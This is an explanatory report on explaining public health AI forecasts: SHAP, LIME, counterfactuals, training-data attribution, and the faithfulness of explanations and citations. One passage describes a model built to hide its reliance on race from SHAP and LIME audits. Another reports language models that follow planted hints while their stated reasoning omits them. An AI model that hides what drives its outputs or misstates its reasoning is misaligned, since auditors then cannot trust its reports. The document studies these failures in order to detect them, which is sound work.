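To explain their model's predictions, Zhu and colleagues computed SHAP values and averaged their absolute values. The previous week's case count ranked highest, with a mean of about 263. The share of tests positive for influenza A followed at about 141, then the shares for the H3N2 subtype (71) and for influenza B (48). Weather had less influence, with means of about 28 for the weekly average of maximum temperatures and about 26 for wind speed. Zhu and colleagues concluded that recent cases and laboratory findings mainly drove the model, with weather as a supplementary influence. They call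 this epidemiologically plausible and write that it increases confidence in the model's internal logic. They also expect such explanations to help health departments, weather agencies and hospitals agree on a response.

The conclusion about the ranking is reasonable, since last week's flu cases should be a good guide to this week's. The step from plausibility to confidence is weaker, because an explanation can be plausible, meaning it looks right to someone who knows the subject, without being faithful to what produced the output. The study's main text reports no test of faithfulness. Two of the top features also overlap, because H3N2 is a subtype of influenza A, and SHAP divides the credit for the information they share. An official who saw only the figure of 71 could easily underestimate how much the model relies on influenza A as a whole.

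A ranking averaged over many weeks is a global explanation and may not explain a particular forecast. The model predicted 1,162 cases for each of the six weeks from 26 May 2025, while the actual counts ranged from 1,247 in the first week to 908 in the last. All six counts fell within the forecast's uncertainty range, but a health official might well ask why the forecast did not change. An analyst would need the SHAP values for those six forecasts to answer. The ranking also has no signs, so the value of 28 for temperature does not show whether cold weather raised or lowered the forecast.

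*Explainable AI for Disease Outbreak Surveillance*, by Hashemi, Litinska and colleagues, describes a Swedish project, still under way in December 2025, that is also trying SHAP on outbreak alerts from software that detects unusual patterns in disease data.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A complicated model may behave simply across cases similar to a given one, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour in that range, which shows which features push the output up or down for such cases, and how strongly.

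For the forecast of 160, the steps are as follows:

1. Make variants of the case by switching features "off", here by replacing this week's value with a typical one.
2. Run the model on every variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case. Ribeiro and his co-authors use exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance and σ determines how wide the neighbourhood is.
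4. Fit a linear model with few features to the results, so that close variants count most.
5. Read its coefficients as the explanation.

With two features there are only four variants. Suppose the model gives the same four forecasts as before and the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Wastewater | Emergency visits | Model's forecast | Weight | Linear model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 160 | 1 | 159 |
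| On | Off | 130 | 0.5 | 132 |
| Off | On | 120 | 0.5 | 122 |
| Off | Off | 100 | 0.2 | 95 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 95 and adds 37 for wastewater and 27 for emergency visits. These coefficients are close to the SHAP credits of 35 and 25, and the total is 1 below the real forecast. Different weights would give different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and they derive the weights for which the same kind of regression returns the Shapley values. In this example, those weights force the linear model to give exactly 100 and 160 at the two ends, and the coefficients become 35 and 25. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is one of the shortcuts for models with many features.

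LIME is quick for ordinary models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained each prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her own knowledge.

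Such a list can expose a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Similarly, a public health model that predicted outbreaks from a hospital's identification number would score well on the hospitals in its training data but poorly on new ones.

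The paper also notes that if the model curves sharply even close to the case, no linear model will fit it there, and LIME's coefficients can mislead. An analyst can measure the misfit by comparing the last column of the table with the third, and report it along with the coefficients.

### Counterfactual explanations

A health director may care more about what would have changed the result than about how much each input contributed to it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes explaining an output by stating which input values led to it and which other values would have led to a different output, with everything else the same. The ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible.

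The ratio rule's January forecast led to no alert. A counterfactual explanation is that the department would have sent one if the previous week's count had been 142 instead of 120.

Finding such a statement for a complicated model takes a search. The paper does it by choosing new inputs *x′* that minimise

λ × (f(*x′*) − *y′*)² + d(*x*, *x′*)

where f is the model, *y′* is the output that the analyst wants to reach, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the real ones. The program raises λ step by step until the output comes close enough to *y′*. It can also start from several random points, which may lead to several different counterfactuals.

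Inputs have different units, so the distance measure can't simply add up the raw changes. One more emergency visit, for example, is a much smaller change than one more degree of temperature. The paper divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of that input's values from their median, and adds up the results. This measure favours counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain to a layperson.

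In the January case, the alert would also have gone out if the count for the week before had been 89 instead of 125, because the ratio would have been higher. If weekly counts typically lie 20 from their median, this change has a distance of 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8, while raising last week's count to 142 has a distance of 22 ÷ 20 = 1.1. The smaller change is also the more useful explanation, because last week's count did pass 142 when the late reports arrived. A count of 89 for the earlier week was never realistic, since every hospital had reported and late reports would have raised the count. The paper similarly warns that a counterfactual has to describe a possible world as well as a near one.

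Counterfactuals can also reveal some kinds of unfairness. In the paper, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. A health agency could run this check on a system that ranks people by risk. But even if no counterfactual changes a person's race, race may still have affected the score.

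### Tracing a prediction to its training data

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals take the finished model as given, while training-data attribution identifies which training records led the model to give a particular output. The most direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Testing every record this way in a dataset of a million would require a million retraining runs.

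Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how the model would respond to a tiny change in one record's weight in training, and extrapolate to removing the record altogether. Their formula for the influence of a training record *z* on the error for a test case *t* is

I(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

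L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a record. The gradient ∇L gives the direction and rate at which that error changes as the model's weights (its internal numbers, also called parameters) change. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. The sharper the curve, the less removing one record shifts the weights. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* records changes the error on *t* by about −I ÷ *n*.

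Suppose, for example, that a department uses a one-parameter model, which predicts next winter's peak in weekly admissions as the average of the last ten peaks. That average is 100, and one of the ten peaks was 190. The loss is half the squared error, which makes H equal to 1. The next peak turns out to be 150, so the loss is ½ × 50² = 1,250. The gradients are 100 − 150 = −50 for the new winter and 100 − 190 = −90 for the old one, so the influence is −4,500, and the formula predicts that removing the old winter would raise the loss by 450. The average without that winter is actually 90, which gives a loss of ½ × 60² = 1,800, an increase of 550. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, even though the department removed a tenth of its data. With thousands of records, removing one changes the average much less, so the approximation for a model like this one is far closer.

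The record of 190 helped this prediction, because the error grows without it. Publications differ on which sign they give a helpful record. In Koh and Liang's formula, a helpful record has negative influence, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to a record whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. A reader has to know which convention applies before interpreting a list of "positive" records.

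Koh and Liang tested the estimates by retraining the model. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for the 500 most influential training images. But the theory assumes that training has reached the single best set of weights, and neural networks generally don't have one.

### Attribution for large models

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate influence exactly for networks much larger than the digit classifier by working backwards through every step of the training run. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and then retrained it with different random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data removed. The method's predictions of the retrained models' losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The accuracy falls when more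 of the data are removed at once. The result also applies only to one specific model, because the method fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, both of which an agency would have to store.

The main obstacle is the computing required, which for each output is three to five times that of the training run itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual influences from them, but its largest language model had only 92 million parameters. The training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe.

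Approximations that need less computation can be applied to larger models and datasets. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies one based on gradients to a model with eight billion parameters and 365 million training passages. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model slightly towards and away from a text it has written, then look for the training samples on which the model's error changes most.

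The choice of attribution method can change which training documents rank as most influential. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information produced moderately similar scores. Methods that used different kinds, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed little, and their agreement varied with the task. An agency that reports "the most influential training documents" should therefore name the method it used.

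Searching for matching text doesn't require gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's answer with its entire training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The system finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlaps and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer because an index sorts the training text in advance.

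An OLMoTrace match shows that a phrase in the answer was also in the training data, which can help a reader find a web page and judge its reliability. Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. For example, if a summary repeats a false claim about vaccines, OLMoTrace may find ten websites that make the same claim. Some systems cite documents that they retrieve before writing, and these citations work differently and fail in different ways.

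### Which agencies could use these methods

| Method | Run the model on altered inputs | Model's weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Needed | Not needed | A sample, for the average |
| LIME | Needed | Not needed | Typical values only |
| Counterfactuals | Needed | Helpful for a faster search | Typical spread of each feature |
| Influence functions | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
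| MAGIC | Not needed | Needed, with the full training run | Needed, in the original order |
| OLMoTrace | Not needed | Not needed | All of it |

An agency that trains its own model on its own surveillance data, as Anhui's does, can meet every requirement that applies to its model. Influence functions require a model whose error changes smoothly with its weights, so they don't suit decision trees. But nine years of weekly training data come to only about 470 rows, and an ordinary computer can retrain a small tree model once without each row. This is more accurate than any approximation. People outside the agency have fewer options, because the Anhui data are not public and the authors decide on each request for access.

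A department that buys a forecasting or ranking system can use SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals if the vendor lets it run the model thousands of times on altered inputs. It could ask for this access in the contract, along with a sample of background data. A county that receives only a forecast can't use any of these methods. CDC collects predictions from the FluSight teams, so it can calculate how much each team's forecast moved the ensemble, but it needs a team's model to find out which data moved that team's forecast.

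Language models are harder to trace because a department that uses a commercial chatbot usually has neither its weights nor its training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that attribution is limited where the data are proprietary. Free software such as *Bergson* (2026), which includes MAGIC, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) reduces the programming work but cannot supply the missing data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several non-profit projects that publish all of their training data, and an agency could choose one of their models. Running a private copy of OLMoTrace requires a server with 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which a national agency or a large university partner could afford. A small health department could use the public version for the models it covers, as long as the department submits no confidential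 text.

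## When does a post-hoc explanation misdescribe the model?

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) attributes the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to Jacovi and Goldberg. A reader can judge plausibility by looking at a chart, but testing faithfulness requires changing the model's inputs and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

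### Inputs that rise and fall together

Suppose a model forecasts admissions using only the wastewater signal, W. The signal is 1 in high weeks and 0 in low weeks, each half of the time, and the forecast is 100 + 60W admissions. Emergency visits are high in exactly the same weeks, but the model never uses them. In a high week the forecast is 160, which is 30 above the average of 130. One standard version of the Shapley value attributes all 30 to wastewater, while another attributes 15 to wastewater and 15 to visits.

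The two versions differ in how they fill in a missing feature. To get the forecast from visits alone, the interventional version keeps V at 1 and draws W from all weeks, high and low, which gives 130. The conditional version draws W only from weeks with high visits. Wastewater was high in all of those, so the result is 160. For a set S of available features, the two formulas are

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(*x*_S, X_rest) ]

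conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = *x*_S ]

where E is the average, *x* stands for this week's values and X for values from past weeks.

| Order | Interventional credit (wastewater, visits) | Conditional credit (wastewater, visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater, then visits | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Visits, then wastewater | 30, 0 | 0, 30 |
| Mean | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which flu indicators rarely are.

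The same thing happens with real health data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gave BMI no credit. The conditional version gave BMI some credit, because it is correlated with the features the model used, and gave those features less.

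The interventional version also has a fault, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as low wastewater with high visits. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such artificial cases for two correlated features, and many lie far outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. This does no harm in the wastewater example, because the model doesn't use visits. A model that used both features could produce nonsensical outputs for the impossible weeks, and those outputs would affect the credits.

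There is also a case for crediting a feature that the model never reads. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems in both versions, but it cites redlining, where lenders used a person's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, as an example of why such credit can make sense. A risk score that uses postcodes can likewise depend on race without taking it as an input, and only the conditional version would give race any credit.

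Chen and colleagues reply that the right version depends on the purpose. When they let hypothetical loan applicants change the features ranked highest, following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking identified more of the 40. Their reply seems right, and it means that someone tracing what the software computed needs the interventional version. If a chart isn't labeled with its version, the reader can't tell whether the model used emergency visits at all.

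### Equally accurate models

Suppose the department replaces the model with one that forecasts 100 + 60V. Its forecasts match the first model's in every past week, so no accuracy test on past data can tell the two models apart. The interventional version now attributes all 30 to visits, while the conditional version still attributes 15 to each signal. The difference matters when the two signals stop moving together. For example, if heavy rain dilutes the sewage, only the first model's forecast falls.

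An agency can end up with either of two such models depending on the random seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of them, meaning that retraining could reverse the order of correlated features. If two features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to the individual model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature.

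For gradient boosting, the technique in the Anhui flu model, they derive a formula for how strongly the model favours whichever correlated feature it happens to pick first. The factor is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, although their experiments showed that it needs a downward correction. A computer has checked the proofs, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but this check cannot show whether the assumptions fit a particular flu model. One assumption is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it.

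To fix this, Caraker and colleagues train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values. In their tests, this reduced reversals to below 1%, but it reports ties between features that the data cannot separate. The average is good evidence about which signals matter for flu in general, but poor evidence about the 14 January forecast if a single model produced it. That model may have relied entirely on visits, while the average divides the importance among several features. To trace a forecast, the department should explain the stored model and use the retrained ones to find out how much of the ranking is due to chance.

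### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can give different explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often run into this. The data scientists minded when methods disagreed about which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's credits are on different scales.

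Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features that are also in the same position in both. If one method ranks wastewater first, visits second and temperature third, and another swaps the first two, feature agreement is 100% and rank agreement is 33%.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted a criminal risk score from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 10%. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to another group of practitioners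 and researchers. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. Similarly, incidence and prevalence are both correct counts of a disease but can move in opposite directions. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between the methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the comparison data, the meaning of a missing feature and the size of LIME's neighbourhood. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

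That answer removes the contradiction, but the official still has two charts and no way to tell which one addresses her question. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and concludes that a test with one method cannot show that a model's explanations are stable in general. In its image recognition experiments, one network's results varied by 1.3% across methods, while another's worsened by 17.3%.

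Comparing methods is still a useful check, but disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning and adds that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. For example, interventional SHAP and LIME may both run a flu model on weeks of data that could not occur and give the same misleading answer.

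### The impossibility theorem

Some limits remain even if the features are independent and everyone uses the same method. For example, a model might have one input, the wastewater signal, which is low, medium or high equally often.

| | Low signal | Medium signal | High signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's forecast | 20 | 130 | 150 | 100 |
| Model B's forecast | 150 | 130 | 20 | 100 |

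In a medium week, SHAP attributes 30 admissions to the signal in both models, because each forecasts 130 and averages 100. Yet a rise in the signal would raise the forecast in model A and lower it in model B. A positive attribution means that the signal raised the forecast relative to the average, but not that a further rise in the signal would raise it more.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem applies generally to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties.

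The proof needs three conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, the comparison data must include values outside the range that the question covers, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to bend sharply, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these conditions, any rule for inferring the model's local behaviour from the credits satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

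which is no better than guessing. If a reader's rule is sure to recognise a rising forecast 80% of the time, some model with a falling forecast will lead the rule to report a rise at least 80% of the time.

This is a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP can fail on less extreme models. For a very simple family of curves with one input, they show that the credit has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, which included wine, credit and image data but nothing on public health. They then tested whether the explanations could show if a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed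 on others, and nobody could have known in advance which would work.

Attribution methods remain accurate in several respects despite the theorem. SHAP values still add up exactly to the gap between a forecast and the average forecast. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. The proof as it stands doesn't cover decision trees, because their outputs change in steps, although models A and B could both be small trees. SHAP also satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two are incompatible, contrary to how Caraker and colleagues describe it.

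A simple remedy for an unreliable explanation is to change the input and rerun the model. One run shows whether a 10% stronger wastewater signal would raise the forecast, but broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if a model has ten features and its output cannot jump abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether it responds noticeably to small changes, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For a small forecasting model, that many runs take a modest amount of computing.

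### Explanations that hide a feature

A developer can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes a model that uses a biased feature, such as race, for real people but an innocuous one for the artificial cases the explanation methods create. In tests on criminal justice and credit data, the explanations usually ranked the innocuous feature first, while the decisions about real people remained discriminatory. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

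A health agency that trains its own models has little reason to worry about this trick, because someone has to build it in. An agency that buys a system for ranking patients by risk has more reason to worry, especially if the contract accepts a clean SHAP chart as proof of fairness. It can protect itself by comparing the scores of real people from different groups who have similar health needs, because the bias can only have an effect if it changes those scores.

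Newer explanation methods may also help. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents its method as invulnerable to this kind of manipulation and repeats the 2019 test on the same three datasets. The hidden models in that test are simple if-then rules based on race or gender, so the test offers little guidance on a commercial model that combines race with dozens of other features.

A feature can also be hidden less conspicuously, without dishonest code. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left the model and the SHAP software unchanged and altered only how the data recorded age or race. For one person in a census dataset, age was the most important feature when recorded in years. When they grouped ages into 12 equal bands, the importance SHAP assigned to it fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and it dropped to fifth place. Merging White people with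 either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

Public health agencies routinely group ages and ethnicities to protect privacy or match older reports, so grouping can make an explanation misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. The remedy is to choose the grouping before seeing the explanation and record that choice with the result. If the agency has kept the ungrouped data, an auditor can run the explanation with and without the grouping.

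### Reading attributions as causes

The attribution "wastewater: +30" describes the model's output, but an official may take it to mean that virus in the sewage is causing 30 admissions. An attribution describes the causes of flu only to the extent that the model's inputs are causes of flu, and virus in wastewater is a result of infections that have already happened. If a utility disinfected the sewage before the sampling point, the model's forecast would fall by 60, but just as many people would be ill.

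A true cause can also receive almost no credit in a model when another input carries the same information. Weather ranked low in the Anhui study, but the model also included last week's case count, which already reflects the effect of last week's weather. The low rank is therefore not evidence that cold weather matters little for flu.

In the gene simulation, a ranking by Shapley values recovered many true causes, but Chen and colleagues had built the simulation so that the genes directly determined the response. A health department has no guarantee that its model's inputs directly determine the outcome. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even more rarely. A high attribution can suggest a hypothesis for an epidemiologist to study, but deciding on an intervention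 requires evidence about what happens when someone intervenes.

### When a chart agrees with epidemiology

Researchers often infer that a model's logic is sound because its most important features make epidemiological sense. The Anhui team, for example, wrote that plausible SHAP results increased its confidence in the model. Whether such results should increase confidence depends on how often an unsound model would produce equally plausible ones.

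Suppose that 70 of 100 forecasting models rely on real signals of flu and 30 rely on an accident of the data, such as a hospital's reporting schedule. If nine in ten of the sound models and six in ten of the unsound ones give plausible charts, there will be 63 plausible charts from sound models and 18 from unsound ones. Seeing a plausible chart would then raise an analyst's confidence that the model is sound from 70% to 78% (63 out of 81). If only one in ten unsound models gave a plausible chart, that confidence would rise to 95% (63 out of 66).

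Flu data probably resemble the first case more than the second. Nearly every input rises in winter, so a conditional attribution can credit a plausible variable for the influence of an artefact correlated with it. The developers also chose inputs that made sense, such as case counts, laboratory results and weather, so almost any ranking of them will look reasonable.

Implausible charts are more informative than plausible ones. In the LIME experiment on religious messages, the word "Posting" appeared near the top of the chart, which exposed a fault that the accuracy score had not shown. An odd feature is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is at fault, since the explanation may be wrong or the model may have found something that experts had missed.

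A better test of soundness is to examine periods when the usual signals diverged. In early 2020, for instance, many people avoided emergency departments, so visits became a worse guide to infection. An analyst can check whether the forecast stayed accurate in such weeks, and whether it changed with the features that the chart ranks highest.

### Written reasoning from language models

When an analyst asks a language model why its summary rates an outbreak as serious, the model writes a fluent list of reasons by predicting the next word, as it does with any other text. Nothing in that process forces the reasons to match the calculations behind the rating, so separate methods are still needed to trace it. Training on millions of human explanations teaches the model what a good reason looks like, which favours reasons that sound plausible.

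Researchers test a model's stated reasons by removing or changing part of the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on clinical questions by removing medical concepts that they had cited. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical terms had driven the answer, with the proportions for diagnostic findings, pathology and treatment in between. The paper recommends treating a model's explanation as a hypothesis about its reasoning.

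These percentages may understate how faithful the explanations are. If a patient has three symptoms and any two are enough for the diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the diagnosis, even if the model used all three. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that closed-source models gave weakly faithful explanations on medical questions, but it also warns that deleting text may disturb a model in ways unrelated to its reasoning. In the same study, lay readers rated all the models' explanations about equally good, while physicians saw differences between them.

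In another test, researchers plant a misleading hint in the question, such as a remark that favours a wrong option, and check whether the model mentions the hint after following it. Many recent models first write a long "thinking" text and then a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed such a hint on exam questions. The thinking text and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the thinking text refers to the hint and the answer leaves it out.

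Measurements of faithfulness are uncertain. In *Lie to Me*, a language model rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model rated 82.6% as faithful. Comparing two systems therefore means little unless both figures come from the same rater. Exam questions with planted hints also differ greatly from an outbreak report, although a user's leading question ("this is probably just seasonal, isn't it?") works much like a hint.

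*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. Checking whether each stated reason is true therefore does not show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The review describes one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removes reasoning steps one at a time and counts a step as causal only if the answer changes. The review found no clinical work that compares the written reasons with what happens inside the model.

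Officials can check a system's written reasoning as an argument even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. If a summary rates an outbreak as serious because hospital admissions have doubled, and they have, the rating has support wherever it came from. But the reasoning must be faithful to the system's actual process if someone uses it as a record of how the system works, for example to predict how it will treat the next outbreak or to establish why it missed the last one. A department that wants such a record should store the thinking text as well as the answer, where the vendor provides it, and rerun the question without the suspected influence.

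### What lies behind the variable

Even a faithful attribution only shows how much each input contributed to a forecast, not why the input changed. Suppose a linear model adds 1.2 admissions to its forecast for every flu admission last week. The usual count is 120 and last week's was 160, so SHAP correctly attributes 1.2 × 40 = 48 of the forecast admissions to "last week's admissions". But 34 of the 40 extra admissions were counted because a hospital group had just begun to include suspected cases along with confirmed ones. The new definition therefore accounts for about 41 of the 48 admissions, but the SHAP chart can't show this.

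SHAP calculates its credits from the model, this week's values and the comparison data. Two weeks with identical values get identical credits, even if one count reflects an epidemic and the other a change in reporting. SHAP also can't distinguish a real change in the vaccination rate from one caused by a survey switching from telephone to web interviews, or a real fall in cases from one caused by a laboratory losing its funding. LIME and counterfactuals have the same limitation because they also use only the values.

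Developers can reduce the problem by adding features that describe the reporting, such as the share of hospitals that have sent in their counts. The explanation can then attribute a change in the model's output to a change in reporting. However, this works only if somebody foresaw the change and the model has past examples of it to learn from, which usually don't exist for a new case definition.

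The department can learn more by combining the attribution with its provenance records. The analyst can use the chart to identify last week's admissions as the input to check, then find each hospital's count in the data snapshot and the definition it used in the agency reports. She can then rerun the forecast without the 34 suspected cases. She needs both records because the provenance covers every input without showing which ones mattered, and the attribution doesn't show where the data came from.

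### Models that people can read

Many of these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, and she disputed that such models must be less accurate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* summarises her objection that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful and may present correlations instead of the original computation.

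Public health already uses several kinds of readable model. A scoring rule for restaurant inspections might give three points for a serious violation last year, two for a recent complaint and one for a new owner, and inspectors would visit the restaurants with the highest totals first. A standard surveillance algorithm is just as easy to follow. If emergency visits have recently averaged 20 a day with a standard deviation of 4, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, the software raises an alert above 20 + 3 × 4 = 32 visits, so anyone who receives an alert at 35 can see why.

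Additive models are more flexible. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so a reader can look at the wastewater curve and see what any value contributes. They can lose accuracy because they leave out interactions. In the earlier flu example, where two high signals together added an extra 10 admissions, the best additive model misses each of the four forecasts by 2.5 admissions. No hospital would notice an error of that size, but larger interactions produce larger errors.

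Evidence on how much accuracy real public health systems lose by using readable models is thin and mixed. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. In Anhui, however, the readable Prophet model was more accurate than the gradient-boosting program, though less accurate than the combined forecast. That comparison covered only one province in one season. Most FluSight models failed to beat a simple baseline in 2021–22, which shows that complexity doesn't guarantee accuracy. But the teams also used classical methods, so the result doesn't show that readable models are more accurate.

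Readable models also have limits, despite Rudin's argument for them. A decision tree with 500 branches is too large to read in practice. Correlated inputs cause trouble for readable models too. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, a technique for fitting short linear formulas, tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The reader can see what the formula computes, but may wrongly conclude that the dropped features are unrelated to the disease. A scoring rule, like SHAP, doesn't show that a hospital has changed its case definition. No readable model can summarise 200 outbreak reports.

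Kraemer and colleagues report that speakers at the World Health Organization forum suggested that adding AI components to classical models might help public health teams feel more confident without losing control over decisions. The more the AI component contributes, the harder the forecast is to understand. If a compartmental model forecasts 150 admissions, an official understands most of the final forecast when a neural network adjusts it to 155, but very little when the network adjusts it to 240.

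An agency can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by running both kinds of model on its stored snapshots and comparing their alerts as well as their average error. Suppose the complex model misses by 12 admissions a week on average and the readable one by 14, but both cross the alert threshold in the same weeks. The extra accuracy wouldn't have changed any alerts, so the agency could use the readable model and do without post-hoc explanations. If the complex model had caught two surges that the readable one missed, most directors would rightly keep it and accept explanations that need checking.

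## How do language models link statements to sources, and do the links hold?

If a language model condenses 200 outbreak reports into a one-page summary and links each statement to its source, a reader can check the summary against the reports, even though she can't follow how the model produced it. Many systems produce these links by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Every step, from choosing the documents to attaching the citations, can introduce errors that make the links unreliable.

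### From a document collection to a cited answer

Suppose a county health department builds a RAG system from its own guidance, and a school nurse asks it how long a child with a certain infection must stay home. The rule was 10 days until 2024 and is now 5 days, or 10 for children with weakened immune systems.

Staff first choose the documents. If they leave the old guidance in the collection, the system may answer "10 days" and cite an official document that contains that rule. Someone who follows the link will find nothing wrong unless she notices the date. Systems that search the open web have no such collection to update. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common consumer health questions and examined the 615 sources it cited. About three quarters were established sources such as hospitals, government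 agencies and Wikipedia. But 40.7% either dated from before 2020 or showed no date, so a reader would have struggled to tell whether the advice was current.

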